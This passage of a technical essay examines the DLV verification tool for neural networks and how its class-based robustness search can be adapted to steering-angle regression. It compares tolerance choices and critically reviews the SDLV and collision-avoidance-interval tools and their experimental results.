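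Unreachable activations should be very common in real networks. The digit classifier that Huang and colleagues tested takes 784-pixel images and has 21,632 neurons in its first layer. The activations that images can produce therefore occupy a thin slice of the activation space, and changing a few neurons while holding the others fixed will usually give an activation that no image produces. Since DLV did recover images from this layer, the solver presumably had to match only the chosen neurons and could let the rest vary. In that case, two images that match on those neurons may have different classes, so it is essential to run the network on the image the solver finds.

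The recovered image may also be further from the original image *x* than the user intended. If the search starts in a hidden layer and the user has specified no region of images, Huang and colleagues propose accepting any image that produces the activation and has a different class, however far it is from *x*. Such an image may still be a useful counterexample, but someone has to check that it looks like the original.

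Running the network on the reported input remains the standard test of a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which the organisers discard the output a tool claims and recompute it from the input in a fixed software environment. The input must satisfy the specification with no allowance for rounding. The same check would suit DLV, because a solver works with exact real numbers while a network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and an image file can store only whole pixel values. Either difference could undo a class change if the input lies close to a class boundary.

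### A two-dimensional example

The small network from the discussion of Theorem 2, which classifies points as above or below a curve, illustrates how the search moves from one layer to the next. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each and two outputs. Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy exceeds 99%.

In the input layer, the eight manipulations around (3.59, 1.11) miss the class change inside the region, so DLV reports "safe" and moves to the first hidden layer. There it selects neurons 17 and 19, whose values may vary by 3.6 and 3.52 on either side of their values for the input. The new manipulations refine the eight from the input layer. When Huang and colleagues map the resulting points back to the plane, one of them falls on the other side of the network's boundary. DLV has therefore found the error it missed in the input layer, and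 the network is not safe with respect to the manipulations in this layer.

The example shows convincingly that refinement can catch a missed counterexample. It does less to justify searching hidden layers, because a finer grid in the original two dimensions would have found the same error. The argument for hidden layers has to come from large images, where a fine grid over the pixels is infeasible and a few well-chosen neurons might be enough.

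### Experiments on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on four image classifiers in 2016 and 2017. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they let the search change up to 150 neurons, about 0.7% of the first layer. The limit was 500 neurons for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and 1,000 for a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These searches started in layer 1. For VGG16, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the search started in layer 2 with a limit of 20,000 neurons.

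DLV found counterexamples for all four networks. It altered pictures of cars so that the CIFAR-10 network classified them as birds, frogs, aeroplanes or horses. Some of VGG16's errors were milder, such as mistaking a boxer for a Rhodesian ridgeback, another breed of dog. Huang and colleagues report that changing only a dozen neurons in a hidden layer was often enough, even in networks with thousands of them. This supports their rule of choosing neurons with extreme values, at least as a way of finding errors.

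They also compared DLV with two attacks that use derivatives: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) mentioned earlier, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA calculates how each pixel affects the outputs and changes those that most effectively move the network towards a chosen wrong class. In a test on one picture of a 7, FGSM needed a large change before the network classified it as a 9. JSMA found an image classified as a 3 at a Euclidean distance of 0.17 from the original. DLV, using multi-path search on the pixels, also found one classified as a 3, at a distance of 0.14. This shows that a search over many paths can improve on JSMA, but one image is too little evidence to judge how often it does.

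In a larger comparison on 500 randomly selected MNIST images, DLV followed a single path in the first hidden layer, so the results don't measure the benefit of moving between layers. The distances are averages over the successful attacks.

| Method and setting | Images with a counterexample | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, step 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
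| FGSM, step 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, pixel change 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, pixel change 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

JSMA was the best attack in this test, with the highest success rate and small changes. At its largest setting, DLV matched FGSM's success rate with smaller changes on both measures.

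The failures are more informative for verification. DLV found nothing for 47.7% of the images with a limit of 75 neurons, but for only 2% with 450. So the larger search could find a counterexample for at least 95% of the images where the smaller one found none. This does not contradict the smaller search, which covered fewer neurons. But a user who took "no counterexample found" as evidence that similar images were safe would usually have been wrong. JSMA's results also support this. For at least 39.7% of all the images, JSMA succeeded at its smaller setting where DLV had failed with 75 neurons.

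These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In the tool's code repository, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues tell users to install Python 2.7, which its maintainers stopped supporting in 2020, and a 1.x version of the neural network library Keras. Two of the applications are still used to test newer tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark on VGG16 and another on German traffic signs, which uses networks whose weights or activations can only be +1 or −1. DLV was not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues ranked in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds the output for a whole region and splits the problem when needed, much as ABONN does. Tree search is still used in ACT, which came tenth and combines such splitting with ideas from Monte Carlo tree search.

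## Replacing the class label with a tolerance

DLV uses classes only to compare two outputs, so adapting it to a steering network means changing that comparison. The obvious replacement is to accept any command within a tolerance τ of a reference value. The result depends on which value is the reference and which points the search compares with it.

### Three choices of reference

For an input *x* and a region η around it, the usual regression properties all have the form

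|*f*(*z*) − *r*| ≤ τ for every *z* in η,

where *r* is the reference. They differ in how they choose it:

- **The network's own output,** *r* = *f*(*x*). Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this "standard robustness". *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) applies it to a steering network modelled on NVIDIA's, with a tolerance of 30°.
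- **A human label,** *r* = *y*, the command that the driver gave. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) uses this version with a tolerance of 10°. The paper compares simplified copies of a steering network and needed a property that did not depend on any one of them.
- **A fixed interval** [*l*, *h*] for every image, like the bounds that Pulina and Tacchella set for their robot arm. Here *r* is the midpoint (*l* + *h*)/2 and τ is half the width.

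These properties give different results when the original prediction is wrong. In an invented example, the road is straight and the driver's command is 0°, but the network outputs 12°. The tolerance is 5° for the first two properties, and the fixed interval runs from −25° to 25°.

| Reference | Accepted commands | Network outputs 12° on every image | Network outputs 12° at *x* but 0° on a nearby image |
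|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 7° to 17° | Safe | Unsafe |
| Human label | −5° to 5° | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Fixed interval | −25° to 25° | Safe | Safe |

The network fails when its own output is the reference, because it gives the right command on a nearby image. When the human label is the reference, the network fails at *x* itself, before any search. The fixed interval is too wide to detect the error.

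Casadio and colleagues nevertheless argue for measuring the tolerance from the network's own output. They are concerned with training, where a penalty based on the label also applies to a network that is robust but wrong, and so mixes accuracy with robustness. This is a good reason to measure the two separately, but a safety claim needs both, and they are easy to combine. If the network's error at *x* is *e* = |*f*(*x*) − *y*|, and its output stays within τ of *f*(*x*) when the input is perturbed, then its output stays within τ + *e* of the label. For example, an error of 2° and a tolerance of 5° guarantee commands within 7° of the driver's.

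Casadio and colleagues also define a stricter variant, Lipschitz robustness, in which the permitted deviation shrinks in proportion to the distance from *x*:

|*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *L*‖*z* − *x*‖.

If Lipschitz robustness with constant *L* holds up to distance *d*, standard robustness holds with τ = *Ld*. The converse fails because a tolerance does not limit how steeply the output changes very close to *x*. In experiments on two small image classifiers trained for the Lipschitz property, a verifier proved standard robustness for 100% of the test images on one and 97% on the other, but could not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on either.

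### How large a tolerance

A tolerance of 30° may be too large to be useful. *DeepTest* (2017), the paper on the testing tool mentioned earlier, reports a maximum steering angle of 25° to either side in its data, which come from a Udacity driving competition. The 30° property was also checked on Udacity data. If both papers measure the angle at the front wheels, a network that should steer straight could turn the wheels as far as they go and still count as safe. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* uses 10° to be more realistic.

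*DeepTest* ties the tolerance to the network's accuracy instead. It accepts the command for an altered image if

(*y* − *f*(*z*))² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images and the user sets λ. The tolerance is therefore √(λ · MSE), which has the awkward consequence that a less accurate network faces an easier test. The three networks in the paper had errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, apparently on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. With λ = 5, the most accurate network may deviate by 12.5° and the least accurate by 17.7°. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, adopted the same rule with λ = 3. A tolerance derived from how the car would move has a better justification than either a round number or a multiple of the network's own error.

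Using a single reference also assumes that the correct command is the same throughout the region. This is reasonable for small changes in brightness, but *DeepTest* concedes that the assumption fails for large rotations, where the correct steering angle depends on what the rotated image shows. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses a more general relation, which can pair a change to the input with a prescribed change to the output. For example, mirroring an image of a road should change the sign of the expected steering command. A search over pixels could use such a rule, but in a hidden layer there is usually no way to tell which change to the scene a manipulation represents.

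### Steering and braking together

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network for a small robot car that follows a Lego track. The network outputs the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the track's centre in the image. Their property limits the larger of the two coordinates' deviations to a single tolerance, which works because both coordinates have the same unit.

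Steering and braking have different units, so each output *i* needs its own reference *r*ᵢ and tolerance τᵢ. The combined condition is

maxᵢ |*f*ᵢ(*z*) − *r*ᵢ| / τᵢ ≤ 1.

Suppose the tolerances are 5° of steering and 0.1 of full braking. Deviations of 3° and 0.15 are 0.6 and 1.5 times their tolerances, so the braking command makes the whole output unacceptable. Some outputs may still be classes. DroNet, a drone controller in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The paper checks the angle against a tolerance of 10° and requires the collision output to keep its class.

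Separate tolerances for each output can allow dangerous combinations. A sharper turn and harder braking may each be safe alone but together make the tyres lose grip. The user can exclude such combinations by changing the shape of the set of acceptable outputs, since the search only needs to test whether an output lies in the set. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) similarly describes local robustness as the requirement that all inputs in a region lead to the same region of the output space. For a classifier, that output region is the set of outputs that give one class.

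### Why comparing neighbours fails

In the formal definition by Huang and colleagues, diff compares consecutive points on a ladder. The definition relies on classes being transitive, meaning that if *A* has the same class as *B*, and *B* has the same class as *C*, then *A* has the same class as *C*. Letting diff be 0 whenever two consecutive commands are within τ of each other loses this property. With τ = 5°, a command of 4° is close enough to both 0° and 8°, but 0° and 8° are too far apart.

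Small accepted changes can therefore add up. Suppose the tolerance τ is 5° and the search varies one neuron in ten steps, each of which raises the steering angle by 1°. Every check between consecutive steps passes, yet the ladder ends 10° from where it started, which is twice the tolerance. In general, the output can drift by as much as *n*τ over *n* steps.

A complete set of ladders limits the drift. If the box extends *m* spans in each direction, a ladder of at most *m* steps leads from the centre to any grid point, because one manipulation can move all the chosen neurons at once. The drift there is therefore at most *m*τ. With *m* = 1, the value that Huang and colleagues used in their starting layers, the first steps compare every grid point directly with the centre, so changes cannot accumulate. This limit no longer holds when DLV splits the neurons into features and carries changes over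 from one feature to the next, because a path through 30 features can accumulate 30 accepted changes even if *m* = 1.

Requiring the changes along each ladder to sum to less than τ would prevent drift and be closer to total variation in calculus, but it would also reject good networks. An output that alternates between 0° and 1° for ten steps has a total variation of 10°, although it never moves more than 1° from its starting value. Sorting the angles into fixed classes, such as 0° to 5° and 5° to 10°, is no better, because it separates 4.9° from 5.1° but treats 5.1° and 9.9° as equal.

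### Comparing every point with one reference

The fix is to compare every point with the same value *r*. If *f*ₖ is the part of the network after layer *k*, an activation α at layer *k* is "within tolerance" when |*f*ₖ(α) − *r*| ≤ τ and "outside" otherwise. Each activation now has one of two labels, and having the same label is a transitive relation.

Huang and colleagues already compare each point with the original input when they explain how DLV maps activations back to images. For classes, this comparison doesn't affect whether the search finds a change, because a ladder that starts at *x* and leaves its class must do so at some step. For a tolerance, however, adapting the formal definition would introduce drift, while adapting the description of the implementation would avoid it.

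The two labels can even become part of the network. A small extra layer computes the deviation as

|*f*(*z*) − *r*| = ReLU(*f*(*z*) − *r*) + ReLU(*r* − *f*(*z*)),

and the extended network has two outputs, τ and this deviation. If τ is at least as large, the class is "within tolerance". The result is an ordinary two-class classifier. *DNNV* (2021) presents a framework that automates this kind of translation, turning more general safety properties into equivalent robustness problems for verifiers that accept nothing else. Practice is less tidy. Bukhari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN needed modification for their regression task, and when they tried four verifiers through DNNV, one returned "unknown" and the other three returned errors.

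Theorems 1, 2 and 3 still hold when two labels replace the original classes, because their proofs use only whether two points have the same label. A ladder point outside the tolerance proves that the region is unsafe. The whole region is safe if no ladder point is outside the tolerance, the ladders cover the region, and the manipulations are minimal.

The program must check that *x* itself is within the tolerance before it searches for a point whose label differs from that of *x*. If the reference is a human label or a fixed interval, *x* may be outside the tolerance. In the example with the straight road, suppose the network outputs between 11° and 13° throughout the region. Measured against the driver's 0°, every point is "outside", so no label changes and an unmodified DLV would report the region safe. If the reference is the network's own output at *x*, the check always passes.

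Minimality becomes simpler with two labels, within tolerance and outside it. The original definition forbids an intermediate point whose class differs from the classes at both ends of a manipulation. If one end is within tolerance and the other outside, every intermediate point shares a label with one of them. If both ends are outside, the search has already found a violation. Minimality therefore only has to rule out the case where both ends are within tolerance but some point in the manipulation's box is outside it.

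Whether a step is minimal depends on the tolerance τ. If the deviation is 1° at both ends of a step and rises to 5.3° in the middle, the step is minimal for a tolerance of 6° but not for 5°. A user who tightens the tolerance after a successful search therefore can't assume that the old steps are still fine enough, even if every point the search visited meets the new limit.

### What a yes-or-no verdict discards

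Reducing the output to two labels lets the theorems apply, but it discards the size of the deviation. With τ = 5°, a region where the largest observed deviation is 0.5° gets the same verdict as one where it is 4.9°. The second result is less trustworthy, because a much smaller change between grid points would push the output past the limit. If the rate at which the output can change were bounded, the remaining margin could be used to rule out such a violation.

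The verdict can also depend heavily on a tolerance that nobody has justified precisely. For simple image transformations, with its filter for unsuitable transformations held at one setting, *DeepTest* reports 23,391 errors in the same networks with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10.

Reporting the largest deviation found is more informative. A search that finds a deviation of 4.2° refutes every tolerance below 4.2°, and readers can apply their own limit. The search still proves nothing about larger tolerances unless it uses minimal steps. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) similarly uses a verifier to look for the threshold at which each network passes. Another option is to fix the tolerance and look for the largest safe region. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the equivalent for classifiers, a certificate that gives a radius around an input within which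 the class cannot change.

The size of the deviation can also guide the search. If a step raises the deviation from 1° to 4° but stays within tolerance, the search can continue in that direction, which it would have no reason to do from a pass/fail result alone. In DLV's Monte Carlo tree search, the deviation could serve as a reward even for paths that never reach a counterexample. Classifier scores offer similar guidance, which JSMA uses, but a steering deviation has the advantage of being in the same unit as the safety limit. A search that always takes the most promising next step can still miss a counterexample if two changes each reduce the deviation on their own but push it past the limit together.

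## Two tools that adapt the search to steering

Two published tools, both from a group led from Dalian University of Technology in China, adapt DLV to steering. SDLV ("Steering with DLV") appeared in 2021 and the second tool in 2023. Both keep DLV's regions, manipulations and layer-by-layer refinement, and change only the test for whether two outputs have the same class. Both compare each altered image with the original rather than with its neighbour on the ladder, so small accepted changes cannot add up. Neither uses a plain tolerance. SDLV's test has three parts, taken largely from the testing tool DeepTest.

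### Neuron coverage in DeepTest

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by the share of its code that the tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute:

neuron coverage = activated neurons / all neurons.

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold, which *DeepTest* sets at 0.2 after scaling the outputs within each layer. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map. DeepTest treats each map as one neuron and compares its average with the threshold. If an image activates three neurons out of ten, its coverage is 30%. For a set of images, a neuron counts as activated if at least one image activates it.

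DeepTest uses coverage to decide which altered images to keep. It applies two randomly chosen transformations, such as a blur and a rotation, to a driving image. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image activated, DeepTest keeps it and gives those two transformations priority in its next attempts. After too many failures, it moves on to another image. In one network, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Applying seven transformations one at a time, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 images and raised this to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images.

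A new image that activates new neurons does not necessarily reveal an error. To find errors, DeepTest uses the relation described earlier, in which λ multiplies the network's mean squared error (MSE) on unaltered images. It also has a filter, because some transformations change the correct command. A simple transformation at a given strength counts only if

|MSE(transformed images) − MSE(original images)| ≤ ε.

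A 30-degree rotation, for instance, would probably raise the average error so much that DeepTest ignores it. But this filter cannot distinguish an unsuitable transformation from a mild one that the network handles badly, because both produce a large average error.

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's competition. The total is weak evidence about a typical network, because 4,112 of the errors came from one network in artificial fog, where the filter does not apply. DeepTest's developers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, although they call this check subjective. When they retrained one network with some of the fog and rain images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

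### SDLV's three conditions

Wu and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of "same class". Let *x* be the original image, *y* the human driver's command for it, and *z* an altered image. SDLV gives *z* the same class as *x* if all three of these conditions hold:

- **Coverage:** NC(*z*) = NC(*x*), where NC is the neuron coverage of a single image, again with a threshold of 0.2.
- **Accuracy-based limit:** |*y* − *f*(*z*)| ≤ μ · RMSE₀.
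- **Degree limit:** |*y* − *f*(*z*)| ≤ 0.04ξ.

RMSE₀ is the network's root mean square error on *n* unaltered images,

RMSE₀ = √( (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))² ),

and the user chooses μ and ξ. Squaring the accuracy-based limit gives DeepTest's relation with λ = μ². The factor 0.04 in the degree limit comes from the scale of the output, on which 1 stands for 25°. Since 0.04 therefore stands for 1°, ξ is simply a tolerance in degrees.

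Suppose the driver's command is 2°, RMSE₀ is 3°, μ² is 5 and ξ is 5. The accuracy-based limit is then √5 × 3° ≈ 6.7°, and the degree limit is 5°. An altered image that produces a command of 6° differs from the driver's command by 4°, which is within both limits, so the image keeps its class if its coverage is also unchanged. A command of 8° differs by 6°, which exceeds the degree limit and makes the image a counterexample regardless of its coverage.

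The modified algorithm has five steps, of which only the first and fourth are new:

1. Choose μ and ξ.
2. Fix a region in the current layer that satisfies DLV's covering condition.
3. Fix manipulations that refine those of the layer before.
4. For each manipulation, use the three conditions to decide whether the altered image has the class of *x*.
5. If one does not, report a counterexample. Otherwise, report that the network is safe at *x* with respect to this region and these manipulations, and continue in the next layer.

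The conditions refer to the driver's command *y*, but Wu and colleagues assume in their experiments that the network's command for the original image is correct. This assumption matters because a test against the driver's command can fail at *x* itself, before the search begins. If a network's errors followed a normal distribution with an RMSE₀ of 3°, they would exceed a 5° limit on about 10% of original images.

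Coverage is also harder to use in deeper layers. DLV can map a hidden activation back to any image that produces it because the later layers give all such images the same output. But coverage also counts neurons in earlier layers, where two such images may differ, so one may have the same coverage as *x* while the other does not. The activation then no longer determines a class. Searching in the first layer largely avoids this problem, but the refinement from layer to layer does not.

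### Tests on NVIDIA's design

Wu and colleagues trained a network of NVIDIA's 2016 design for more than six hours on a public collection of driving images. The network takes colour images of 135 × 240 pixels and has more than a million parameters, about four times as many as the network NVIDIA described. SDLV extends the original DLV program and uses the same solver, Z3.

For the main comparison, they selected 100 images at random and set μ² and ξ to 5. SDLV followed a single path, starting in the first hidden layer, and could change at most 50, 150 or 300 dimensions (neurons in that layer). It could raise or lower each chosen neuron by one step of size 1. For DeepTest, they used the coverage-guided search with λ = 5. The distances are averages between the original images and those each tool returned.

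| Tool | Maximum dimensions | Images with a counterexample | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | not applicable | 19% | 25,731 | 159.6 |
| SDLV | 50 | 37% | 10,246 | 97.1 |
| SDLV | 150 | 52% | 16,531 | 112.6 |
| SDLV | 300 | 73% | 38,360 | 199.7 |

SDLV found more counterexamples than DeepTest at every setting, but it also has two extra conditions that can flag a counterexample. A separate run with 150 dimensions gives a fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues applied only the accuracy-based limit, which DeepTest also uses. In that run, SDLV found counterexamples for 43% of the same images, more than twice DeepTest's 19%. This is good evidence that SDLV's search is effective at changing the network's steering. It is weaker evidence about danger on the road, because SDLV's changes need not correspond to anything a camera would record, whereas DeepTest's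 imitate weather and camera movement.

The result for 300 dimensions shows again that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists. Of the 63 images for which SDLV found no counterexample with 50 dimensions, at least 36 had one within 300. For some images, SDLV found none even with 300 dimensions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that finding an error in these would take more complex manipulations involving more dimensions.

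The distances are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give their unit. Each image has 97,200 colour values (135 × 240 pixels in three channels), so a Manhattan distance of 38,360 is an average change of 0.39 per value. Wu and colleagues scale the pixels from 0 to 1 before the network receives them. If the distances use the same scale, changes of this size would badly damage the picture, and the driver's original command might no longer be the right reference. If the distances use the usual scale from 0 to 255, the average change would be invisible.

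Wu and colleagues also consider SDLV's larger distance at 300 dimensions an advantage, because larger changes are more likely to mislead other networks. Misleading other networks may help an attacker, but for local robustness a counterexample closer to the original is more serious.

Three experts examined the counterexamples to guard against false alarms, and only those that all three accepted were counted. This is a sensible precaution because unsafe commands are hard to define. But Wu and colleagues do not report how many candidates the experts rejected, which would have shown how well the three conditions match human judgement. The experts also saw only the images that SDLV reported, so they could not find any errors it missed.

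### What neuron coverage contributes

To justify the coverage condition, Wu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between coverage and the predicted steering angle on 3,000 randomly chosen images and found it was −0.25. Rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, −1 if it always falls as the other rises, and 0 if it tends to do neither. They also found that coverage differed significantly between left and right turns. From this they conclude that two commands of the same class should have equal coverage.

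The conclusion does not follow, because with 3,000 images even a weak relationship can easily be statistically significant. A correlation of −0.25 means that the ranking by coverage accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ranking by angle. *DeepTest* reports correlations of −0.10, −0.11 and 0.78 for its three networks, so even the direction of the relationship depends on the network. These correlations also come from comparing different road scenes, whereas SDLV needs evidence about what happens when one scene changes slightly.

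An invented example shows that coverage and steering need not change together. Suppose two neurons have the values *a* and *b*, and the steering command is 0.5*a* − 0.5*b*, where a command of 1 means 25°.

| Change to (*a*, *b*) | Coverage | Command |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.10) to (0.90, 0.10) | stays at 50% | 2.5° to 10° |
| (0.21, 0.10) to (0.19, 0.10) | 50% to 0% | 1.4° to 1.1° |

In the top row, the command changes by 7.5° and the coverage condition doesn't detect it. In the bottom row, one neuron falls below the threshold and SDLV reports a counterexample, although the command has hardly changed. DeepTest uses coverage more safely, because it uses coverage only to guide the choice of images and a separate test to check whether the steering is wrong.

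An image must meet all three conditions to keep its class, so the coverage condition can only add alarms. If coverage is the only condition that fails, the command is within both limits. Such an alarm could reveal a real error only if the limits are too loose, and the direct remedy would then be to tighten them.

Wu and colleagues argue that coverage is needed because loose limits occasionally miss real counterexamples, which a change in coverage can then reveal. To support this, they reran the search on the 100 images with different combinations of conditions, again with 150 dimensions and with μ² and ξ set to 5.

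| Conditions | Images with a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Coverage only | 29% |
| Accuracy-based limit only | 43% |
| Degree limit only | 47% |
| Both limits | 51% |
| Both limits and coverage | 52% |

Adding coverage to the two limits therefore produced one more counterexample in 100 images. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage plays some role. They also note that SDLV still found counterexamples for 42% of images when they loosened both μ² and ξ to 6. But they didn't run the search at those settings without coverage, so the limits alone could account for all of those counterexamples.

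### Two limits on one error

The same table contains a more serious puzzle. The accuracy-based limit and the degree limit both restrict |*y* − *f*(*z*)|, the distance between the driver's command and the network's command for the altered image. An image that meets both therefore satisfies

|*y* − *f*(*z*)| ≤ min(μ · RMSE₀, 0.04ξ).

Both limits stay the same for every image in a run, so only the smaller one has any effect. The search found more counterexamples with the degree limit alone than with the accuracy-based limit alone, so the degree limit was presumably the smaller. Adding the accuracy-based limit should then have left the result at 47%, but the reported figure is 51%.

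Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The search may have varied from run to run, or the experts may have judged the same images differently. Either way, four counterexamples in 100 appeared where the definitions allow no change. This undermines the case for coverage, which depends on a difference of one.

The stated reason for two limits is that comparing with a single human label compensates for possible errors in comparing with a set of labels. But both limits compare the altered command with the same single label, and the set of labels affects them only through RMSE₀. The design may have come from DeepTest, which also has two tests. DeepTest's filter, however, uses the average effect of a transformation on many images to determine whether the transformation counts at all. SDLV's degree limit is also called a filter, but it applies to the same individual error as the other limit.

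Like DeepTest's relation, the accuracy-based limit gives a less accurate network a looser test. The degree limit restricts how loose the test can get, because with ξ = 5 no network may deviate by more than 5°. Wu and colleagues state that RMSE₀ does not affect their verification results, which is true only if the degree limit is the smaller of the two. They do not report the value of RMSE₀.

Their choice of values is not well supported either. They write that their parameters are the best ones found by DeepTest, but DeepTest has no counterpart to ξ. They also argue that a change of more than 6° is very likely to cause an accident, and therefore require ξ to be above 6. That requirement would allow deviations of more than 6° unless the accuracy-based limit is smaller, and the main comparison uses ξ = 5, which does not meet it.

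The results do depend on these choices. On another 100 images, with 150 dimensions, Wu and colleagues tried three settings:

| μ² | ξ | Images with a counterexample | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 63% | 97.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 57% | 104.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 42% | 116.0 |

Stricter limits led to more counterexamples, and to ones closer to the original images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that stricter limits would cause more false alarms in practice. A plain tolerance measured from one reference would involve the same trade-off with one parameter instead of two.

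### Small changes of command and of activation

One counterexample that Wu and colleagues illustrate, from a multi-path search, changes the steering command from 2.57° to 0.23°, a difference of 2.34°. If the original command is correct, as they assume, the new one is well within a 5° limit. The tests with single conditions suggest that the accuracy-based limit was above 5° at the main settings, so the coverage condition may have triggered the detection. Both commands steer the car almost straight ahead, and nothing in the example shows that the difference would be dangerous.

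Wu and colleagues also understate how much of the layer their manipulations change. They report that the first hidden layer has 1,824 dimensions and that two single-path counterexamples changed 27 and 111 of them, or 0.0148% and 0.06%. The correct percentages are about 1.5% and 6%. They evidently added a percent sign to the fractions 0.0148 and 0.06 without multiplying by 100.

The figure of 1,824 may be wrong. NVIDIA's published design has 24 filters in its first convolutional layer. Each filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colour channels and has one added constant, which makes 76 parameters per filter and 24 × 76 = 1,824 in total. This matches the stated number of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues may have reported the layer's parameters instead of its neurons. If the filters move two pixels at a time and stay inside the image, as in NVIDIA's design, the layer would have 24 × 66 × 118 =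 186,912 neurons. Even the 300-dimension search could then change only about 0.16% of the layer, not 16%.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* checked a steering network against a tolerance in 2018, before Wu and colleagues described SDLV as, to their knowledge, the first automated tool for verifying the safety of steering angles. They have a stronger claim to having shown, with SDLV, that DLV's search can produce steering errors in a network of realistic size.

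### A steering interval from collision avoidance

SDLV's developers came to share some of these doubts. In *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization* (2023), Wu, Zhang and colleagues criticised SDLV's test as purely statistical, and too coarse and imprecise for avoiding collisions. They kept DLV's search but replaced all three conditions with an interval of steering angles derived from how the car and the surrounding traffic could move.

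The calculation comes from fail-safe trajectory planning, which Pek and Althoff published in 2018. A fail-safe trajectory is a manoeuvre the car can carry out without a collision even if other road users behave unexpectedly. To find one quickly, the planner uses convex optimisation, which minimises a bowl-shaped cost over a set of options with no holes or dents. In such a problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

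The simplified version in the 2023 tool works as follows:

1. A program called SPOT predicts every place that each obstacle could occupy during a short period, such as the next 1.5 seconds.
2. From these predictions, the planner calculates how far along the road the car may travel without a collision. It then chooses a forward motion that keeps acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) low.
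3. The planner represents the car by three overlapping circles and calculates how far each could move to the left or right at each moment without touching an obstacle.
4. Within those bounds, it chooses the sideways motion with the lowest cost and derives a steering angle from it.

The cost in step 4 is

*J* = ∫ [ *w*₁*d*² + *w*₂(θ − θ_road)² + *w*₃κ² + *w*₄κ̇² ] d*t*,

where *d* is the car's distance from the reference path, θ − θ_road is the difference between the car's direction and the path's, κ is the curvature of the car's own path, and κ̇ is the rate at which that curvature changes. Wu and colleagues set the weights to 0.2, 2, 20 and 20, so the planner strongly prefers gentle steering to staying exactly on the reference path.

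If *c* is the planner's steering angle and *f*(*x*) is the network's command for the original image, an altered image *z* keeps its class if

min(*f*(*x*), *c*) ≤ *f*(*z*) ≤ max(*f*(*x*), *c*).

A new command counts as safe if it lies between the network's original command and the planner's. This accounts for the car's movement, which SDLV ignored. But the original command is always one end of the interval, so any change away from the planner's angle counts as unsafe, however small. If the network's original command is −13° and the planner's angle is −10°, a 2.5° change to −10.5° counts as safe, while a 0.1° change to −13.1° counts as unsafe. A dangerous original command would also count as safe, because the interval always contains it.

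In the nine counterexamples that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the steering command changes by between 0.06° and 1.36°. The smallest change, from −13.12° to −13.06°, is unlikely to make a practical difference in any car. In the two images that they report as safe after changes in 150 dimensions, the command changes by 2.14° and 3.06°, so every illustrated "unsafe" change is smaller than every illustrated "safe" one.

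Some angles in the interval may also be unsafe. The planner returns the angle with the lowest cost, which isn't necessarily at the edge of what is safe. And if an obstacle is straight ahead, the network might avoid it by steering 10° to the left and the planner by steering 10° to the right. The interval between them includes 0°, which leads straight into the obstacle.

### Results of the collision-avoidance test

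Wu and colleagues tested the new tool on 100 random images, using the same network design and a single path from the first hidden layer. It found counterexamples for 91%, 94% and 98% of the images when limited to 50, 150 and 300 dimensions. The average Euclidean distances were 46.7, 78.4 and 87.8, all smaller than SDLV's at the same settings. They list success rates of 37%, 52% and 73% for SDLV and 19% for DeepTest. The SDLV and DeepTest figures, including the distances, are identical to those from 2021, so they probably come from the earlier experiment and may concern different images.

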